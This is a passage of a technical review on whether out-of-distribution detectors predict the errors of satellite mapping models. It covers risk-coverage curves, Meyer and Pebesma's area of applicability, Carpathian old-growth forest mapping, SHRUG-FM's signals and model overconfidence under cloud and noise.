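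Ekim and colleagues tested a change of region by splitting EuroSAT by longitude, so an even simpler detector, the tile's own longitude, would separate west from east with an AUROC of 100%. TARDIS reached 89% without coordinates. An operator usually knows where a satellite image was taken, and needs a detector mainly to learn whether the place looks different enough to matter.

A network seems most likely to improve detection of rivers and highways. Both were hard to detect at the first convolutional layer and much easier in the middle of the network, probably because their shape distinguishes them better than their colour does. But a generative model of the pixels can also learn shapes, and nobody has tested one on these classes.

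## Studies of whether a detector predicts a mapping model's errors

A mapping agency cares about unfamiliar images mainly because its model may get them wrong. The satellite experiments described so far give little evidence about those errors. TARDIS came closest, but its scores were only weakly related to field-mapping accuracy by country. Other studies test the link between suspicion scores and errors more directly, using measured attributes of a place, embeddings, the model's own uncertainty, or a combination of these.

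### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a system may withhold a prediction, usually so that a person can check the image. Two quantities describe how well this works. Coverage is the share of images whose predictions the system accepts, and risk is the share of those accepted predictions that are failures. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the suspicion score is good, also lowers risk.

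Suppose a model maps ten tiles and fails on three. A detector ranks the tiles from least to most suspicious, and the failures come fourth, ninth and tenth.

| Coverage | Tiles accepted | Failures among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 80% | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 30% | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Risk rises as coverage falls from 80% to 50% because the system discards good maps but keeps the failed map ranked fourth. The area under the curve is the average risk over all coverage levels, here 14.1%. A random ranking would average 30%, the same as the overall failure rate, and a perfect ranking would average 6.5%. Some researchers subtract the perfect ranking's area and report the difference, here 7.6 points, as the excess area.

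Unlike AUROC, the area depends on how often the model fails, so it can only be used to compare detectors on the same model and task. The experimenter also has to define a failure. This is easy when each tile has one label, but a flood map can be 70% right, so the experimenter has to choose a cutoff below which a map counts as a failure.

### The area of applicability

Ecologists often map a quantity by training a model on field measurements from a few dozen or a few hundred places and predicting everywhere else. In *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed a way to mark where such a map is reliable. They define its "area of applicability" as the area where the model's average error is about the same as its cross-validation error. Cross-validation splits the training data into parts, or folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others.

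The method rests on a suspicion score, the dissimilarity index, which an operator can calculate without labels from the new area:

1. Scale each predictor, such as elevation or rainfall, by its mean and standard deviation in the training data.
2. Multiply each scaled predictor by its importance *w*ⱼ in the trained model, so that predictors the model hardly uses count for little.
3. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training point.
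4. Divide by *d̄*, the average distance between all pairs of training points.

DI(*x*) = (1/*d̄*) · min over *i* of √( Σ *w*ⱼ² (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢⱼ)² )

For example, a model might use elevation with weight 0.6 and rainfall with weight 0.3. A new pixel differs from the nearest training point by 1.2 standard deviations in elevation and 1.8 in rainfall. The weighted differences are 0.72 and 0.54, and the distance is √(0.72² + 0.54²) = 0.9. If training points are 1.5 apart on average, the index is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6.

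The threshold comes from the training points' indices. Each training point's index is calculated from the nearest training point in a different fold, which matches the conditions under which cross-validation measured the error. Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule from the method's 2021 version, which adds 1.5 interquartile ranges to the upper quartile. If the quartiles are 0.10 and 0.25, the interquartile range is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.475. The pixel with an index of 0.6 is then outside the area of applicability.

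### Testing the index on simulated maps

Meyer and Pebesma simulated the quantity to be mapped so that they would know the true error everywhere. They built 81 artificial maps of Europe from six climate variables and drew 25, 50, 75 or 100 random sample points from each, three times per sample size, which gave 972 prediction tasks. For each task they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 19 climate variables. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the true error inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error almost exactly, with a mean difference of 0.002. The error outside the area was much larger.

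They examined one simulation with 50 sample points in detail. The simulated values ran from 0 to 1, and the cross-validation root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.08. The true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area, 0.38 outside it, and 0.10 over the whole map. These figures imply that only about 4% of the map lay outside the area but accounted for roughly half of the total squared error. Withholding that part would have improved the map considerably while leaving almost all of it covered.

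The dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the absolute error across this map, compared with 0.62 without the importance weights. The disagreement among the forest's 500 trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not match the spatial pattern of the errors. Each tree returns an average of training values, so the trees can agree on a wrong answer far from the training data.

A second version of the simulation used 500 training points in 50 clusters. Random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, because each held-out point had near neighbours in the training folds. Holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. Both estimates were close to the true error inside the corresponding area of applicability, 0.024 for random cross-validation and 0.043 for cluster holdout. The area from random cross-validation was much smaller because it covered only places very similar to the sampled ones.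 Users therefore have to interpret an area of applicability together with the cross-validation scheme used to derive it.

These results are probably better than an operator would get in practice, because the simulated quantity depended entirely on the climate variables, which made unfamiliar conditions the main source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between the detector's score and the model's error on harder tasks, where the predictors leave much of the quantity unexplained. A location far from the training data can also get a good prediction by chance.

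The index also depends on how the user represents the predictors. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm would leave a random forest's predictions unchanged, since the trees only compare values with cutoffs, but it could move a location into or out of the area of applicability. Le Lan and Dinh raised the same objection to density-based detection. Because the index uses only the nearest training point, a single odd measurement can make a region look familiar. Meyer and Pebesma suggest using distances to several neighbours instead.

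### Old-growth forest in the Carpathians

The index works with any predictors, including embeddings. Ratsakatika and colleagues applied it to embeddings when mapping old-growth forest, which has developed for centuries with little human disturbance, in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. Their labels covered 1,016 old-growth parcels and 3,837 other parcels. A baseline model used terrain and distance to roads and footpaths. To this they added either conventional measurements from the Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites or embeddings from one of two geospatial foundation models, AlphaEarth or TESSERA.

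They tested each model on blocks of land it had not trained on. In a stricter test, they also removed all training parcels within 10 km of the test block. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a model with no skill would score 21%.

| Features added to terrain and access | No buffer | 10 km buffer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 47.5% |
| Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 | 76.5% | 68.4% |
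| AlphaEarth embeddings | 76.5% | 70.1% |
| TESSERA embeddings | 84.0% | 72.7% |

TESSERA was clearly best without the buffer. With the buffer, its lead over the Sentinel features shrank from 7.5 points to 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to +11 points. Losing nearby training parcels lowered the score more than losing parcels at random, since removing a random half lowered it by less than four points.

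Ratsakatika and colleagues calculated the area of applicability only for the TESSERA model. The index used the 128 embedding entries and the terrain and access data. The embedding entries together accounted for 87% of the importance, but distance to unpaved roads was the single most important feature. The formula squares the weights, so one feature with a weight of 0.1 counts as much as a hundred features with weights of 0.01. The index may therefore depend on roads and terrain more than the 87% suggests.

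The area of applicability covered about 98% of the forest in the study area and 65% of the 9.9 million hectares of forest in the whole Carpathian range. Coverage was lowest at the extremes of altitude, at 18% below 400 metres and 32% above 2,000 metres. Ratsakatika and colleagues propose collecting new labels in the forests outside the area of applicability, particularly the 320,000 hectares whose nearest training pixel is old-growth. Choosing where to collect labels does not require the index to predict errors precisely.

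The study did not measure the model's accuracy outside the Făgăraș Mountains, so the 65% measures only similarity. Elsewhere in the range, even inside the area, the score is probably closer to 72.7% than to 84.0%, because there are no training parcels nearby. The study calculated the index for only one model, so it can't show whether the index would predict errors better with embeddings or with Sentinel features.

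### SHRUG-FM's three signals

*SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) combines input, embedding and uncertainty signals in one system and tests them against real mapping failures. The system works with a geospatial foundation model, which in the experiments was a small vision transformer with about 23 million parameters, pretrained without labels on Sentinel-2 images from 250,000 locations. A second network, the decoder, turns the transformer's output into a map of burn scars, floods or landslides.

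Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues base the input signal on the scene's location instead of the image, because they argue that raw pixels are too high-dimensional and not very informative. They look up terrain, land cover, rivers, snow and similar attributes in global databases, then convert each attribute to a percentile relative to the pretraining locations. For example, a location higher than 98% of the pretraining locations has an elevation percentile of 0.98. They also estimate how densely the pretraining locations cover the surrounding region.

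The embedding signal compares an image with a summary of the pretraining data. Storing every pretraining embedding would take too much space, so k-means reduces them to 64 cluster centres. SHRUG-FM then calculates two scores. The normalised distance is the distance to the nearest centre divided by the average distance of that cluster's own members. An image three units from a centre whose members average 1.5 units away scores 2. The second score, the nearest centroid distance deficit (NCDD), measures how much closer the image is to its own cluster than to the others:

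NCDD(*x*) = Σ over other clusters *j* of *d*ⱼ(*x*) − (*k* − 1) · *d*_c(*x*)

Here *d*_c is the normalised distance to the nearest centre and *k* is the number of clusters. With three clusters at distances 1, 4 and 5, the NCDD is 9 − 2 = 7. At distances 4, 5 and 6 it is 11 − 8 = 3, which suggests an image that belongs to no particular cluster. But an image at distances 11, 14 and 15 also scores 7, because adding the same amount to every distance does not change the NCDD. The NCDD alone would therefore miss an image that is far from every centre but clearly closer to one than to the others, while the normalised distance would detect it.

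The third signal is the uncertainty of an ensemble, a group of models that perform the same task. For each pixel, the average entropy measures how uncertain each member's prediction is on average, and the mutual information measures how much the predictions differ. If two members give a pixel probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being burnt, the average entropy is 0.33 and the mutual information is 0.37. If both give 0.5, the average entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. SHRUG-FM averages both measures over the pixels that the ensemble flags as possibly burnt, flooded or affected by a landslide. If the ensemble confidently misses an entire flood, there may be no such pixels to average.

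A decision tree combines the signals. It applies at most three yes-or-no tests to each map before accepting or rejecting it, so a user can see why a map was rejected. One tree for burn scars rejected maps with low NCDD, as well as maps with both high NCDD and high mutual information.

### How well SHRUG-FM finds failed maps

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues count a map as a failure if its F1 is below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides, which are harder to map. By this rule, the mapping models failed on 33% of 263 test images of burn scars in the United States, 21% of 1,936 flood patches from around the world, and 53% of 68 landslide patches. The next table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. The first row gives the expected result of discarding images at random.

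| Score | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 21% | 53% |
| Average entropy | 39.1% | 16.0% | 52.6% |
| Mutual information | 24.0% | 15.9% | 49.1% |
| Normalised embedding distance | 22.4% | 21.0% | 61.4% |
| NCDD | 22.5% | 19.8% | 45.1% |
| SHRUG-FM | 16.0% | 11.5% | 39.2% |

On burn scars, the two embedding scores did slightly better than the ensemble's disagreement. On floods, they helped little or not at all. This agrees with Le Bellier and Audebert's result that embeddings can miss water, although that study used a different encoder. On landslides, the NCDD helped, but the normalised distance was worse than random.

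SHRUG-FM had the best area on every task, but its advantage was smaller at the coverage levels an operator would use. If the operator keeps half of the burn-scar images, about 12 of the 131 maps fail with SHRUG-FM, compared with 18 with mutual information and 43 with random selection. At 75% coverage, the NCDD alone had lower risk on burn scars (20.3% against 22.3%), as did mutual information on floods (13.9% against 14.9%). On landslides, mutual information matched SHRUG-FM at 75% coverage and was better by less than one image at 50%.

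Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues also retrained the tree with some of the signals removed, which shows where the improvement comes from.

| Signals available to the tree | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 35.1% | 20.5% | 60.4% |
| Embedding only | 19.8% | 21.0% | 49.4% |
| Uncertainty only | 13.8% | 10.4% | 41.2% |
| Input and embedding | 22.7% | 20.7% | 49.9% |
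| Input and uncertainty | 17.3% | 11.4% | 42.3% |
| Embedding and uncertainty | 13.0% | 10.4% | 38.1% |
| All three | 16.0% | 11.4% | 39.2% |

When used alone to tell failed maps from good ones, the input signals were close to random on burn scars (AUROC 47%) and floods (53%), and worse than random on landslides (42%). Removing them from the full system improved the average result on all three tasks, though on landslides the gain was much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues call this the "Input Paradox" and suggest that the signals add noise when there is little training data. They keep the signals in SHRUG-FM to help human reviewers interpret the result.

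Adding embedding scores to uncertainty changed the area by less than a point on burn scars, not at all on floods, and by three points on landslides, where repeated runs varied by about four. Uncertainty was the only signal that worked on all three tasks. A tree that used only uncertainty also did far better than raw mutual information (13.8% against 24.0% on burn scars). Much of SHRUG-FM's lead in the first table therefore seems to come from training a tree on labelled failures, and less from combining different kinds of signal. The single scores were not trained this way.

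Over 30 repeated runs, the trees selected only one terrain or land-cover attribute, river area, in a single landslide run. The main input signal they used was the density of pretraining locations, which they selected in every flood run and about half of the burn-scar runs. The definitions suggest that the tests without input signals also left out this density. If so, selecting it made flood detection slightly worse.

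The input signals may have failed because the attributes are long-term properties of a place. A valley has the same elevation, slope and average snow cover before and during a flood, so these signals can flag an unfamiliar region but can't respond to haze, a sensor fault or the disaster itself. Another possible reason is that the landslide data come from only 28 events, so a tree could learn which places had failures and wrongly apply this to others.

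The reference data matter too. SHRUG-FM measures familiarity relative to the images that trained the encoder, while the dissimilarity index uses the labelled points that trained the mapping model. The encoder was pretrained on 250,000 locations around the world, so a place can be familiar to it but unlike every labelled flood. The poor result is evidence against comparing images with the encoder's training data, but it gives no evidence about detectors that examine pixels, because SHRUG-FM does not include one.

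The experiment has other weaknesses. The tree learned from failures on the mapping model's own training and validation images, and a model usually makes fewer and different errors on images it has trained on. The reported uncertainty ranges for SHRUG-FM reflect variation between training runs but not the choice of test images, which matters with only 68 landslide patches. The experiment also used only one encoder, and a larger or newer one might give more informative embedding distances.

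### When the model's confidence fails

In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues tested whether uncertainty, SHRUG-FM's most useful signal, stays useful when conditions change. They used a simpler signal, the highest class probability. They trained a small classifier on each of 16 frozen encoders, using clean images from four land-cover and scene datasets, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.

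Average accuracy was 84% on clean images. At the third level it fell to 34% under cloud, 15% under sensor noise and 66% under blur. Nearly all the models became increasingly overconfident as accuracy fell, so abstaining on the 10% least confident images helped less and less, and eventually not at all. Accuracy was 15% at the heaviest cloud level. If abstaining brings no gain there, an agency that withholds 100 of 1,000 such tiles would publish 900, of which about 765 would be wrong.

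The excess area under the risk-coverage curve rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third cloud level and 0.201 at the fifth. Under sensor noise, it fell again beyond the second level, but only because accuracy was approaching chance and a better ranking could no longer reduce the risk by much.

Lehmann and colleagues counted wrong predictions that combined high confidence with a large change in the embedding. These made up about 14% of the test images for satellite-pretrained encoders and 6% for encoders pretrained on photographs. An embedding-space detector might catch such images, since their embeddings had changed. But Lehmann and colleagues measured the change by comparing each corrupted image with its clean copy, which an operator doesn't have. They did not test whether distance from the training embeddings would find the same errors, and left this as an open question.

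The study also tested three ways of making confidence more reliable. Temperature scaling divides all class scores by a single number, here fitted on 400 clean images. At the third cloud level, it left the calibration error of satellite-pretrained encoders practically unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400. Ensembles of five classifiers helped partly at that level but still left large errors. A Gaussian-process classifier, which estimates a range of possible class scores instead of one, roughly halved the overconfidence under severe cloud. But it raised the calibration error on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108.

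The ensemble result is a reason for caution about systems like SHRUG-FM. All five classifiers received the same embedding from the same frozen encoder, so any relevant evidence missing from the embedding was missing for all of them. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues filtered their flood patches for cloud and measured disagreement between members instead of the confidence of the average prediction. Nobody has tested SHRUG-FM's signals on the corrupted images.

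Tests on clean images don't help an operator choose an encoder whose confidence is trustworthy. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders by calibration error on clean images and again at the third cloud level. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The researchers simulated the corruptions and did not fine-tune the encoders, so results could differ with real haze or a fine-tuned model.

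### What an operator can compute

The most useful signal in SHRUG-FM comes from an ensemble and needs the most memory and computation, which is a problem on a satellite with limited power and memory. The decoder has about 41 million parameters, or 164 megabytes at four bytes each. If every ensemble member has its own decoder, five take up 820 megabytes, and the satellite has to run all five on each image. The 64 cluster centres need about 100 kilobytes, assuming embeddings of 384 entries, the usual size for a small vision transformer. Shield also keeps its stored data small because of the limits on board. Attributes of a location use even fewer onboard resources, since an operator can calculate them on the ground before the satellite takes the image. The same is true of a dissimilarity index based on terrain and climate, but it doesn't reflect what the new image shows.

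An embedding signal like SHRUG-FM's also requires access to the encoder's pretraining data, at least once, to find the cluster centres, and many developers don't provide these data. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that 39% released no model weights. Of the 126 papers that named their pretraining data, 94 used a combination of data that no other paper used. An operator therefore usually can't reuse one model's cluster centres for another, even as an approximation.

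Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues recommend that developers publish cluster centres and attribute percentiles with the model. Until they do, an operator can compare new images with the labelled images used to train the mapping model, as the dissimilarity index does. This comparison can't show whether the encoder was trained on images of similar land.

Some developers supply embeddings without the source images. AlphaEarth provides 64 numbers and TESSERA 128 for every 10-metre pixel, summarising a year of satellite observations. Anyone who downloads only these numbers can calculate a dissimilarity index or a nearest-neighbour distance, or train an ensemble of classifiers on them. But a reconstruction or likelihood detector needs the pixels, and the outputs of the middle layers, which worked best for TARDIS, are not included. A yearly summary may also contain little information about a flood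 that lasted a week.

The user can download free Sentinel images of the same place and run a pixel-based detector on them. But that detector would examine individual images, while the map depends on a summary of many. A cloudy image could trigger an alarm even if clear images from the rest of the year had produced an ordinary embedding.
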